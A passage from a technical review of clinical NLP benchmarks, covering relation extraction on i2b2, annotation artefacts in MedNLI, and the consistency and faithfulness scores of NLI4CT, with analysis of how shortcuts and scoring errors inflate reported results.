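| What the system does when it looks for the terms | Relation F1, terms already marked | Relation F1, end to end |
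|---|---|---|
| Finds all three | 1 | 1 |
| Marks "X-ray" instead of "Chest X-ray" | 1 | 0.50 |
| Misses "pneumonia" | 1 | 0 |

The middle column never changes because the system doesn't have to find the mentions in that version of the task. In the last row, the system still has an entity F1 of 0.80, but it misses both relations because pneumonia is part of each. Even without such a central term, errors add up because every relation has two ends. A system that got each span exactly right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get both ends right for only 72% of pairs, so its relation recall could not exceed 72%.

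Brokman and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and o1, end to end on seven biomedical datasets, made up mostly of abstracts of published papers. The prompts described the task and the output format and included a sample completed form, but no solved examples from the datasets. The models scored close to fine-tuned systems. Their two main weaknesses were handling texts with many relations (one dataset has abstracts with more than 50) and identifying where terms begin and end, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above.

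"Close" is imprecise here because Brokman and colleagues found that three earlier systems had each been scored with a different version of F1. One version counted a relation as correct only if the boundaries of all mentions of its entities were right, while another accepted a single correct mention and dropped texts without relations from the test. In ChemProt, one of the seven datasets, over a quarter of the abstracts contain no relations, so dropping them removes many opportunities for false positives. Brokman and colleagues accept any annotated name for an entity, but the model must reproduce it exactly. If a model returns "hypertension" and the annotators marked only "hypertensive", the whole relation is counted as wrong. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do much better on long texts, but mismatches in wording would remain.

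### What the entity types give away

When the terms and their types are given, a classifier can identify many relations without reading the sentence. A simple rule could label every test–problem pair "test reveals problem", label every treatment–problem pair "treatment given for problem", and call all pairs of problems unrelated. By D'Souza and Ng's counts, 5,664 of the 14,630 relations it predicted would be right, and it would find 60% of the true relations, for an F1 of 0.47.

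Chauhan and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the terms themselves. They trained and tested a convolutional neural network, an older and simpler model than BERT, on different versions of the i2b2 text. In one version, they replaced each annotated term with its type, as Peng and colleagues did in BLUE ("TEST showed PROBLEM"). In another, a program searched for medical terms and replaced each with the word "Entity". They also scored how well the model detected that a pair was related, regardless of the type of relation.

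| Text given to the model | F1 for the relation | F1 for detecting any relation |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 0.598 | 0.832 |
| Terms replaced by their types | 0.688 | 0.844 |
| Terms replaced by "Entity" | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The model scored nine points higher when it saw only the types of the two mentions, such as treatment or problem, instead of the specific drug or disease. Improving the model by adding word representations from a clinical version of BERT helped less, raising F1 only to 0.631 on the original text. The types mainly helped the model decide which relation a pair had, and scores for detecting whether a relation existed hardly changed. This makes sense because knowing the types reduces the eight possible labels to five for a treatment and a problem, two for a test and a problem, and one for two problems.

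These results don't quite show that the words are useless, because the second version hid the words but also added the experts' type labels, which the model with the original text did not have. Chauhan and colleagues did not report a version with both words and types, which would separate the two effects. The drop in the last row is also not purely due to the missing types, because the program that chose which terms to hide would not always pick the same ones as the annotators.

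Replacing terms with their types can remove misspellings from the model's input. If someone has already marked "pnuemonia" as a problem, the model receives PROBLEM instead of the misspelled word. Where researchers use such placeholders, this could help explain why typing errors reduce relation extraction performance only slightly, as in the experiments by Moradi and colleagues.

A few trigger words can also indicate the relation. D'Souza and Ng used 136 handwritten patterns, each combining two entity types with some typical wording. The pattern "due to PROBLEM by TREATMENT", for example, suggests that the treatment caused the problem. The patterns were right 84% of the time when they applied, but they found only 12% of the relations. Many sentences have no such clear signal. "After" appears in "her pain resolved after surgery", where the verb "resolved" shows that the treatment helped. It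 also appears in an example of harm from *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records*, in which a patient became briefly unresponsive after a dose of Benadryl.

Matching whole stretches of wording works better than matching a few triggers. Another of D'Souza and Ng's systems replaced the two terms with their types, found the training example with the most similar words around them, and copied its label. This simple method had an F1 of 0.614, compared with 0.621 for their reimplementation of the winning system from 2010, which used 37 groups of features.

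The original winner had scored 0.737, but on the larger set of notes available at the time. Peng and colleagues used that score as the best earlier result to compare with BERT's 0.764 in BLUE. Their test set has 6,293 relations, whereas the original had 9,070, so the 2.7-point gain is a difference between scores on two different tests. If the reimplementation is a fair guide, the real improvement was much larger. Even a single model's score can vary greatly with the choice of notes. Chauhan and colleagues' network scored 0.598 on the test notes and an average of 0.701 on held-out parts of the training notes.

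In the training notes, no sentence described a treatment as improving one problem while causing or worsening another. D'Souza and Ng therefore also prohibited their system from giving such combinations, along with a few others, and its F1 rose from 0.678 to 0.696. But this pattern does not hold in medicine generally. A doctor could easily write "Prednisone controlled the asthma but caused hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), and the system could not get both relations right. This defect would barely lower its benchmark score if such sentences are as rare in the test notes as in the training notes.

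A more direct check would be to edit sentences so that the correct relation changes but the entity types don't. Changing "nitroglycerin caused headache" to "nitroglycerin relieved headache" keeps the treatment and the problem in the same places but changes the relation from harm to benefit. A model that relied mostly on types would probably give the same answer for both.

### Prompted models in English and Turkish

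The type shortcut becomes much stronger when a test contains no unrelated pairs. Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, built such a test from i2b2 sentences, with 1,500 examples for training and 500 for testing. They also machine-translated it into Turkish, and medical students, doctors and a professional translator helped correct the translation. For each sentence, the model is given two terms and must choose which of the eight relations holds between them, without the option of answering "none".

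The sentences were chosen to keep the original proportions of the relations. If those proportions match D'Souza and Ng's counts, someone who knew whether each mention was a problem, a test or a treatment would get about 84% right by always picking the most common relation for each pair of types. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every item has one correct label and gets one answer, so this rule would have an F1 of about 0.84.

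| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Turkish | DeepSeek-V3, English | DeepSeek-V3, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with fixed reasoning steps | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.602 |
| Random solved examples | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.842 | 0.788 |
| Solved examples similar to the test item | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.852 |
| Similar examples with a short reason for each answer | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.918 | 0.858 |

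Without examples, both models score below the simple rule. They may still have used the sentence, because the rule benefits from information about which relations are common, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. The best result, 0.918, is about halfway between the rule's score and a perfect score. This is a real improvement over the rule, but much smaller than a reader would infer from 0.918 by assuming that guessing scores one in eight.

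Aidynkyzy and colleagues conclude that prompting beats fine-tuning. Their main fine-tuned model, PURE, scored 0.733 in English after training on the 1,500 examples and 0.846 after training on 13,832. But the best prompts also depend on the labelled data, because a retrieval program trained on the labelled sentences searches them for examples with similar wording and terms. A hospital copying this method would still need experts to label many sentences first.

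The Turkish results can also serve as a robustness test, because translation changes all the wording of a sentence but keeps its correct label. With the zero-shot prompt, the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.812 in English to 0.588 in Turkish. When the prompt included similar examples, it fell only from 0.900 to 0.844. The drop depended heavily on the prompt, so a single figure for this model's robustness to translation would be misleading.

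### From one set of notes to another

A hospital's notes usually differ from the ones a model was trained on. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference lowers performance in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*. They annotated 1,588 notes from four sources under one set of rules: 1,342 from UT Physicians, a group of clinics in Texas; 146 from MTSamples, a public collection of sample reports; and 50 each from MIMIC-III and i2b2. They trained BERT models and several versions of Meta's LLaMA on 1,413 notes, 1,292 of them from UT Physicians, and kept all the i2b2 notes for testing.

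Their relation task differs from the eight-label one, even on the i2b2 notes. It connects a problem, test, drug or other treatment to 16 kinds of modifier, including severity, body location, dosage and negation. The LLaMA prompt marks the main term, and the model has to find and label its modifiers. In "No further intervention was done", for example, the prompt marks "further intervention" as a treatment, and the model should mark "No" as a negation. Because only one of the two terms is given, the task falls between classifying marked pairs and end-to-end extraction.

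| Exact F1 | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, BERT | 0.921 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Entities, LLaMA-3-70B | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Relations, BERT | 0.898 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.703 |
| Relations, LLaMA-3-70B | 0.937 | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.744 |

Between the UT Physicians notes and the i2b2 notes, BERT lost 12 points on entities and LLaMA-3-70B lost only 6. On relations, both lost a little over 19. LLaMA-3-70B, the larger model, scored higher throughout, but it coped better with new notes only when finding entities. Under relaxed matching, LLaMA-3-70B fell from 0.953 to 0.828 on relations and BERT from 0.914 to 0.785, so about a third of the loss came from differences in where spans start and stop. The rest came from the models missing modifiers, mislabeling them or marking ones that the annotators had not.

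This cannot all be attributed to the change of hospital. BERT did worse on relations in MTSamples, which was in its training data, than in i2b2, which was not. The 96 training notes from MTSamples were perhaps too few, or those notes may be harder. The mix of relations also differs, with negations making up about 23% of relations in the UT Physicians test notes and 8% in the i2b2 notes. Negations are probably among the easier relations to find, because doctors express them with a few words such as "no" and "denies". Separate scores for each kind of modifier would show whether they are, but Hu and colleagues do not report them.

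Some of the i2b2 notes also come from a hospital represented in the training data. Beth Israel Deaconess supplied both these notes and the ones in MIMIC-III, and 25 MIMIC-III notes were used for training. Those 25 notes seem to have helped a lot. When Hu and colleagues trained BERT on them alone, it scored 0.783 on entities in i2b2, almost as high as the 0.798 it reached with all 1,413 training notes. Its relation score was 0.634, against 0.703 with all the notes. On UT Physicians, the BERT trained only on MIMIC-III had an entity F1 of just 0.661. A test on a hospital with no connection to the training data could therefore produce larger losses than those in the table.

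BERT and LLaMA-3-70B also make different kinds of mistakes, which the F1 scores don't show. On the i2b2 relations, BERT had higher recall (0.766 against 0.727) but lower precision (0.649 against 0.761). If a person will check every output, BERT might be the better choice because it misses fewer modifiers. It is also much faster, taking 1.6 seconds per i2b2 note where LLaMA-3-70B took 35.7. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for institutions that already have plenty of their own labelled notes, and the LLaMA models for those that don't.

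## Textual inference with MedNLI: whether one sentence follows from another

Textual inference often requires a system to add medical knowledge that the sentence leaves out, whereas in relation extraction the answer is usually somewhere in the sentence. MedNLI, the best-known clinical dataset for textual inference, has 14,049 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. Its main weakness is that the wording of a hypothesis often indicates the label, so a program can do fairly well without using the premise.

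### How doctors wrote the pairs

Romanov and Shivade took their premises from the intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III. The doctors on their team recommended the Past Medical History section as the most informative part of a note. A simple program found that section by its heading, and the researchers randomly sampled sentences from it. The doctors discarded sentences from which nothing useful followed, such as a fragment with only a date.

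For each remaining premise, a doctor wrote the three hypotheses (true, possibly true and false) using only the premise, medical knowledge and common sense. The instructions gave an example of each for a patient with type II diabetes. The true sentence was "Patient suffers from a chronic condition", the possibly true one was "Patient has hypertension", and the false one said the patient's insulin levels were normal without any medication.

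In a pilot, two radiologists wrote hypotheses and then labelled each other's. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78. Most of the disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true", because one doctor would consider what is generally true and the other would consider exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. Two more doctors then joined, and the four covered 4,683 premises in six weeks. Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money to collect second opinions on the full dataset, so the correct label is normally the one the writer intended.

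MedNLI has 11,232 pairs in its training set, 1,395 in its development set (for tuning models) and 1,422 in its test set. No premise appears in more than one set, so a model can't have memorised a test premise during training. It can still learn the writers' habits, because the same four people wrote for all three sets.

### One premise and three hypotheses

Here is an invented premise in the style of these notes:

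> Permanent afib, on warfarin, INR 4.8 on admission.

| Hypothesis | Label | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes a blood thinner | Entailment | Warfarin is a blood thinner |
| The patient has had a stroke | Neutral | Afib (atrial fibrillation) makes a stroke more likely, but many patients never have one |
| The patient has a normal heart rhythm | Contradiction | Afib is an abnormal heart rhythm |

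A harder hypothesis would be "The patient is at increased risk of bleeding". It also follows, but recognizing this requires knowing that the INR measures how slowly blood clots and that the usual target for such a patient is 2 to 3. Romanov and Shivade found that this kind of inference was very hard for their models unless the same number had appeared several times in training. Abbreviations also caused errors. For a premise beginning "No CP", meaning no chest pain, their models failed to conclude that the patient had no angina.

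The models' most common mistake was confusing entailment with neutral, which is also where the radiologists disagreed most. Prompted language models may have extra trouble here, because the MedNLI instruction that Wu and colleagues use names the three labels without defining them or saying that medical knowledge is allowed. This leaves it unclear how strict "entailment" is. Having medical knowledge may not be enough either, since *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that language models recalled clinical facts almost perfectly but systematically failed to use them in inference.

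### Guessing the label without the premise

An annotation artefact is a pattern in a dataset, left by the people who wrote it, that reveals the answer. Researchers look for artefacts in inference datasets by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that such a classifier correctly labelled about 67% of pairs in SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and 53% in MultiNLI, which draws on several kinds of writing. Romanov and Shivade, who had copied SNLI's method to build MedNLI, ran the same test on it and got a score of 61.9.

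Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, confirmed this result and looked for the cause. Their classifier, fastText, uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. After training on the hypotheses and their labels, it scored 62.6 on the test set, where guessing would score 33.3. These are its answers:

| Correct label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
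|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 255 | 151 | 68 |
| Neutral | 126 | 290 | 58 |
| Contradiction | 69 | 60 | 345 |

It found 73% of the contradictions but only 54% of the entailments.

The labels can probably be predicted from the hypotheses more accurately than this, because fastText is a weak classifier. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of T5, a much larger language model from Google, scored 61.7% on MultiNLI from the hypotheses alone.

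### Three writing habits

Herlihy and Rudinger first listed the words most strongly associated with each label. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain words such as "possible", "high risk" and "comorbidities". Neutral ones mention common conditions and behaviours such as obesity and smoking. Contradictions contain phrases such as "normal heart rhythm", "normal blood sugars" and "no treatment". Each of the top words appears in less than half a percent of the hypotheses with its label, so the classifier's score must come from many weak clues. The median hypothesis has five words whatever its label, so length is not one of these clues.

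They then added the premises back and tested for three habits the doctors might have had. They found matching pairs automatically using MeSH, a medical vocabulary arranged as a tree from general to specific terms.

| Habit | What counts as a match | Most common label | Share of matches with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general term | The hypothesis names a broader category of something in the premise | Entailment | 45.2% |
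| Plausible cause | The premise names a condition, drug or procedure, and the hypothesis names a likely cause, such as smoking or alcoholism | Neutral | 57.8% |
| Everything is fine | The hypothesis repeats a term from the premise and adds a negation or a word such as "normal" | Contradiction | 83.8% |

If the habits had nothing to do with the labels, each share would be about 33%. A more general term is therefore only a weak clue, and someone who answered "entailment" every time they saw one would be wrong more often than right. Herlihy and Rudinger attribute this to the similarity between entailed and neutral hypotheses. Negation and mentions of good health are much better clues to contradiction. The patients were all in intensive care, so a doctor who needed a false statement could write that something was normal.

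The three habits also match the examples in the instructions quite closely. "Chronic condition" is a more general term for diabetes, and normal insulin levels mean that everything is fine. Hypertension is a common condition that often accompanies diabetes but does not cause it. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that prompts like these reinforce the habits.

Strict matches are uncommon, however. For each habit, Herlihy and Rudinger report a χ² statistic, which grows with the number of matching pairs and with how unevenly they are spread over the labels. These statistics imply that the everything-is-fine pattern covers roughly 750 of the 14,049 pairs, the general-terms pattern at most about 930, and the causes pattern at most about 410. Most of the classifier's correct answers must therefore come from looser versions of these habits or from other patterns, such as a contradiction that calls something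 normal without repeating a term from the premise.

### Separating easy pairs from difficult ones

Herlihy and Rudinger also divided MedNLI into easy and difficult pairs with an algorithm called AFLite. Its steps, for the version without premises, are:

1. Represent each hypothesis as a list of numbers by averaging the numerical representations of its words.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on different random samples of 5,620 examples, and test them on other examples.
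3. Give each example a score, which is the share of its tests in which the classifier chose the right label.
4. Move the 500 highest-scoring examples to the easy set, provided that their scores are above 0.75.
5. Repeat until a round finds fewer than 500 such examples or fewer than 5,620 remain. Whatever is left is the difficult set.

Running the algorithm again on the premises and hypotheses together gave a different division. The table shows how fastText, trained on the whole training set, scored on the test pairs.

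| F1 on test pairs | All | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, hypothesis only | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Always the most common label | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| fastText, premise and hypothesis | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Always the most common label | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Without the premise, fastText fell from 0.63 to 0.40 on the difficult pairs, only three points better than always giving the most common label. Some drop was inevitable because the algorithm removes the pairs that simple classifiers get right, but the size of the drop shows that little of the shortcut is left in the difficult set, at least for a classifier of this kind.

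fastText did worse overall when it had the premise as well as the hypothesis. It pools the words of both sentences, and the average premise is more than three times as long as the average hypothesis (20 words against 5.8), so the premise dilutes the useful clues in the hypothesis. It also can't compare the two sentences, which the task requires. Its score of 0.40 on difficult pairs with the premise is therefore weak evidence of how well BERT, or any later model that can compare them, would do.

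Writing a dataset without such clues is difficult, and language models seem no better at it than people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4 and two other models write hypotheses for part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate. Another approach is to generate the hypotheses by rule. Blanck and Noble (2026), in *Logic, inference, understanding*, point to SICK, a general dataset made this way, on which classifiers without the premise do no better than always giving the most common label. A third approach is to judge every premise against the same fixed list of hypotheses, as in ContractNLI, which *SDOH-NLI* (2023) cites as a precedent. The same hypothesis can then be true of one premise and false of another, so its wording reveals less about the label.

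### What the shortcut does to perturbation tests

A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer however badly a researcher damaged the premise, so it would look perfectly robust to typing errors in the premise. Even if the errors fell on random words in both sentences, more than three-quarters would be in the premise because it is longer.

Real models probably use the shortcut of answering from the hypothesis alone for some pairs and not others. Suppose a model does this for 40% of pairs, and damage to the premise changes its answer on 20% of the rest. The damage would then change only 12% of all answers, which understates its effect on the pairs where the model uses the premise. A small loss on MedNLI could therefore mean that a model handles errors well, or that it often doesn't use the text containing them.

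Negation causes a different problem. The next table applies four edits to the invented warfarin example. The last column gives the answer a model would probably choose if it had learned only the doctors' habits.

| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | Likely answer from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell "afib" in the premise; hypothesis "The patient has a normal heart rhythm" | Contradiction | Contradiction |
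| Replace "Permanent afib" with "Normal heart rhythm" in the premise; same hypothesis | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Change "takes a blood thinner" to "takes no blood thinner" | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Change "has had a stroke" to "has had no stroke" | Neutral | Contradiction |

The model gets the first and third rows right without understanding anything about the patient. It would also score perfectly on a test that only negated entailed hypotheses, because the correct answer would always be contradiction. Negating neutral hypotheses as well, or changing the premise but not the hypothesis, would reveal this lack of understanding.

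Two of the errors that Romanov and Shivade list look like the result of this shortcut. In one pair, the premise is that a head CT was negative for bleeding, and the hypothesis is that the patient has a brain haemorrhage. In the other, the premise is that the patient denied headache, and the hypothesis is that the patient has headaches. Neither hypothesis contains a negative word, and most of the models classified the pairs as neutral instead of contradiction. But ClinicalBERT's error on the aortic stenosis pair from Moradi and colleagues doesn't fit the shortcut, because the model chose neutral even though the hypothesis contained "did not show". These examples are too few to show how often models use the shortcut.

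### Whether stronger models read the premise

The artefacts prove that a shortcut exists, but a model trained on both sentences does not have to use it. Fine-tuned models score much higher than fastText did without the premise. *AMMU* (2021), a survey of biomedical language models, lists MedNLI accuracies of 83.45% and 84.7% for systems built on BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT. Unless the hypotheses alone contain far more clues than fastText could detect, these systems must be using the premise for many pairs. Low scores are harder to interpret. The small language models in *Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models* score between 0.07 and 0.55 on MedNLI, all below fastText, but the scores far below 0.33 probably reflect trouble with the answer format.

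Nobody seems to have published a test of large language models on Herlihy and Rudinger's difficult pairs. The best evidence on whether models use the premise comes from tests on general English text.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested RoBERTa on SNLI. They chose pairs that a simple word-based classifier or a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. Changing the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara turns the contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get most of the edited pairs wrong.

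RoBERTa, trained normally on both sentences, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. So its answers usually depended on the premise, even though its training data was full of artefacts. Edits like these, with known correct answers, can show much better than typing errors whether a model uses the premise or relies on artefacts. The clinical-trial benchmark NLI4CT applies such edits to medical text.

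Elazar and colleagues used an automatic test and found more reliance on the hypothesis. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another pair. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the model should switch to neutral. They replaced the premise rather than deleting it because deletion would give the model a kind of input it had never seen, and its answer would be hard to interpret.

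On MultiNLI, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. On RTE, an older inference dataset whose hypotheses contain fewer clues to the answer, the models that had learned the task changed their answers at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 changed its answers in 92.9% of MultiNLI cases when given no solved examples but in only 62.0% when given nine, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. Few-shot prompting can thus raise a benchmark score while making a model rely less on the premise.

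Elazar and colleagues fixed the problem in a fine-tuned model simply by adding swapped pairs labelled neutral to the training data. T5-large then changed 99.7% of its answers, up from 71.5%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But a model could pass this test without reading carefully, by checking whether the two sentences share any words.

If the swap test were run on MedNLI, a doctor would have to check the new labels. Nearly every hypothesis is about "the patient", so a random premise may still contradict it. For example, "The patient has a normal heart rhythm" would be false for any premise about atrial fibrillation. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI for a similar reason, after finding that "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked.

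Models can also ignore the premise and judge the hypothesis by what they learned in pretraining. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis rarely followed. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly predict entailment when they had separately labelled the hypothesis true. Because this shortcut comes from pretraining data, removing artefacts from a dataset would not remove it. It probably matters less for MedNLI, whose hypotheses describe unnamed patients, than for statements of general medical fact.

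The most recent evidence on negation is more encouraging. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight models on artificial sentences about whether a person had visited a place. When both the premise and the hypothesis say that John did not visit, the hypothesis follows, but a model that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction would get this wrong. Qwen3-8B was almost always right, whether the negation was in one sentence, both or neither. Phi-4 Mini was less accurate with negated sentences but still tended towards the right answer. Doan and colleagues also found parts of the models' internal states that represent whether the two sentences agree. Replacing such a part with its counterpart from a prompt with the opposite relation reversed the answer more than 99% of the time, provided the sentences described the same event.

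Four of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested were less than 60% accurate when the two sentences described different events, such as visits to different places, and the right answer was that one could not tell. The stroke hypothesis in the warfarin example is such a case, since the premise doesn't mention a stroke. Natural sentences were also harder. On 155 groups of four MultiNLI pairs, made by negating either sentence, both or neither, Qwen3-8B got all four right in 54.8% of groups and Phi-4 Mini in 18.1%. They varied the negation with forms such as "never" and "failed to", but did not test the ones doctors use most, such as "denies" and "negative for".

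## Textual inference with edited clinical-trial statements: NLI4CT

MedNLI's test pairs are all unedited, so checking whether a model uses the premise requires a separate test. NLI4CT (Natural Language Inference for Clinical Trials) includes such a test. Jullien and colleagues released the edited version of this dataset for SemEval-2024 Task 2, which introduced the consistency and faithfulness scores.

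### Trial reports, statements and edits

The premises come from 1,000 reports of breast-cancer trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a register run by the US National Library of Medicine. Each report has sections on who could take part, the treatments given, the results, and the adverse events (side effects and other harm during the trial). A premise is one of these sections, or one from each trial when the statement compares two. It can be up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long and often contains many numbers. Clinical experts wrote the statements, each labelled either entailment or contradiction, with no neutral label.

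The training set has 1,700 statements, the development set 200 and the test set 5,500. Only 500 of the test statements are originals. The other 5,000 are edited versions of them, intended partly to catch models that rely on annotation artefacts. Jullien and colleagues illustrate the edits with a true statement about how long a trial's treatment protocol lasts:

| Edit | Example | Correct label | Test statements of this kind |
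|---|---|---|---|
| None | The protocol lasts 14 days | Entailment | 500 |
| Paraphrase | The treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Added definition | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | The protocol lasts 2 weeks | Entailment | 224 |
| Contradictory rewording | The protocol spans an entire year | Contradiction | 1,500 |
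| Numerical contradiction | The protocol lasts 3 hours | Contradiction | 276 |

The definitions came from a thesaurus of cancer terms. ChatGPT wrote the other edits, and people corrected or discarded the faulty ones. Numerical edits are rare because many statements contain no numbers. The organisers left the training set unedited and kept the details of the edits secret until the competition ended, so that models could not learn the patterns in the edits.

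### The two formulas

Let f be a system's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. For each pair, y is the original statement and x is an edited version of it. Then

Consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|)

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

The first sum covers pairs with the same correct label, and the second covers pairs with different correct labels where the system labeled the original statement correctly. Every term is 0 or 1, so each score is a proportion of the pairs.

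The two contradictory edits always produce a false statement, so they change the label only if the original was true. Half of the 500 originals are true, which gives 750 contradictory rewordings and at most 276 numerical contradictions for measuring faithfulness. These make up at most about a fifth of the edited statements, and they test only changes from true to false.

The remaining pairs count towards consistency, including some whose meaning changed a great deal. For example, if the original statement wrongly gives the length of a protocol as 20 days and the edited one wrongly gives it as a year, both are labelled as contradictions.

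### Systems that always give the same answer

A program that always answers "entailment" has a consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0. It correctly labels 250 of the 500 original statements. For the entailment label, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

Jullien and colleagues describe their F1 as a macro average over the two labels, which would give this program 0.33. But Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2024), in *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, report 0.67 for it under the competition's scoring, and 0.00 for a clinical version of BERT that always answered "contradiction". Both values are the F1 for the entailment label alone. Six of the 25 teams in the published results scored below 0.67 on this measure, which is worse than always answering "entailment".

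The BERT model that always answered "contradiction" got every true original statement wrong, so there are no pairs on which the formula can compute faithfulness. Aguiar and colleagues nevertheless report a faithfulness of 1.00 for it. The scoring code seems to have counted how often a system called the edited statement a contradiction, regardless of its answer to the original. If so, a system could raise its faithfulness score just by answering "contradiction" more often.

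### The 2024 results and their correction

Jullien and colleagues originally reported an average faithfulness of 0.719 and an average consistency of 0.67. Four of the 25 teams reached 0.9 on faithfulness, but only one reached 0.8 on consistency. The rank correlation with F1 was 0.62 for faithfulness and 0.8 for consistency. The systems seemed better at detecting changed meaning than at ignoring changed wording.

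The consistency figures were wrong. An *Erratum* explains that the code had compared the answers on edited statements with the correct labels instead of with the system's own answers on the originals, so it had measured accuracy. The corrected consistency scores average 0.776, and ten teams reach 0.8. The rank correlation between corrected consistency and F1 is only about 0.45. The original correlation of 0.8 was high largely because both F1 and the miscalculated consistency score measured how often a system was right.

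According to the *Erratum*, the paper's overall conclusions remain unchanged. But average consistency is now higher than average faithfulness, and only 12 of the 25 teams have a higher faithfulness than consistency. These are some of the individual results:

| Team | Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, original | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral-8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
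| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| D-NLP | Gemini Pro | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| IITK | Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Concordia University | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Of the 25 systems, Concordia's had the highest corrected consistency. Its other scores were close to those of a program that always answers "entailment", so the high consistency does not show that it performs well. GPT-4 had the highest faithfulness without any fine-tuning, and *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports no sign that the test data had leaked into GPT-4's training. NYCU-NLP came close to GPT-4's score with a much smaller, fine-tuned model.

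### High faithfulness with a mediocre F1

*IITK at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a system that prompted Google's Gemini Pro without solved examples. Its results are harder to interpret because its faithfulness of 0.90 was among the four best, but its F1 of 0.69 was only 0.02 higher than always answering "entailment" would score.

One possible explanation is a tendency to answer "contradiction". Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) warn in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* that this can produce high faithfulness, and their results fit this. With no solved examples, their SOLAR model had an F1 of 0.63 and a faithfulness of 0.90. With two, F1 rose to 0.71 and faithfulness fell to 0.83. Aguiar and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they gave Flan-T5, a Google model, one example with both a correct and an incorrect explanation. The model got 82% of the contradictions right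 but only 20% of the entailments, for an F1 of 0.28 and a faithfulness of 0.85.

The edited contradictions may also be easier than the ones the experts wrote. A year is obviously not 14 days, whereas an expert's false statement might differ from a long table of side effects by a single number. A system could then catch most of the edits and still miss many of the original contradictions. Separate accuracies for true and false originals would help show which explanation is right for IITK. The D-NLP team used the same model with different prompts and had a higher F1 but lower faithfulness, so these scores reflect the prompts as well as Gemini Pro.

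### Scores for each kind of edit

Averaging over all the edits hides large differences between types of edit. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues tested a SOLAR model with two solved examples. Its F1 was 0.71 on the original statements, 0.69 on paraphrases and 0.54 on numerical paraphrases. The two-point drop on paraphrases is weak evidence for their conclusion that the model was oversensitive to changes in wording. The drop on numerical paraphrases is much larger, but it comes from only 224 statements.

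When a report gave a treatment cycle of 21 days, the model wrongly accepted statements that the cycle was 28, 30 or 31 days long, but rejected the other lengths tested between 26 and 34. All three accepted numbers are lengths of a month, so the model may have been matching familiar ways of describing a cycle instead of comparing the numbers. Writing a medical abbreviation such as "HER2" in lower case could also change its answer.

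The added definitions were a weaker test for this team because their program kept only the first sentence containing the word "trial", which usually removed the definition before the text reached the model. Other teams wrote their own edited statements and trained on them. Both methods are sensible in a competition, but the resulting scores may be a poor guide to how a system would handle an edit its developers hadn't thought of. Jullien and colleagues raise this concern about the teams that trained on edited statements.

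### Knowledge and inference tested separately

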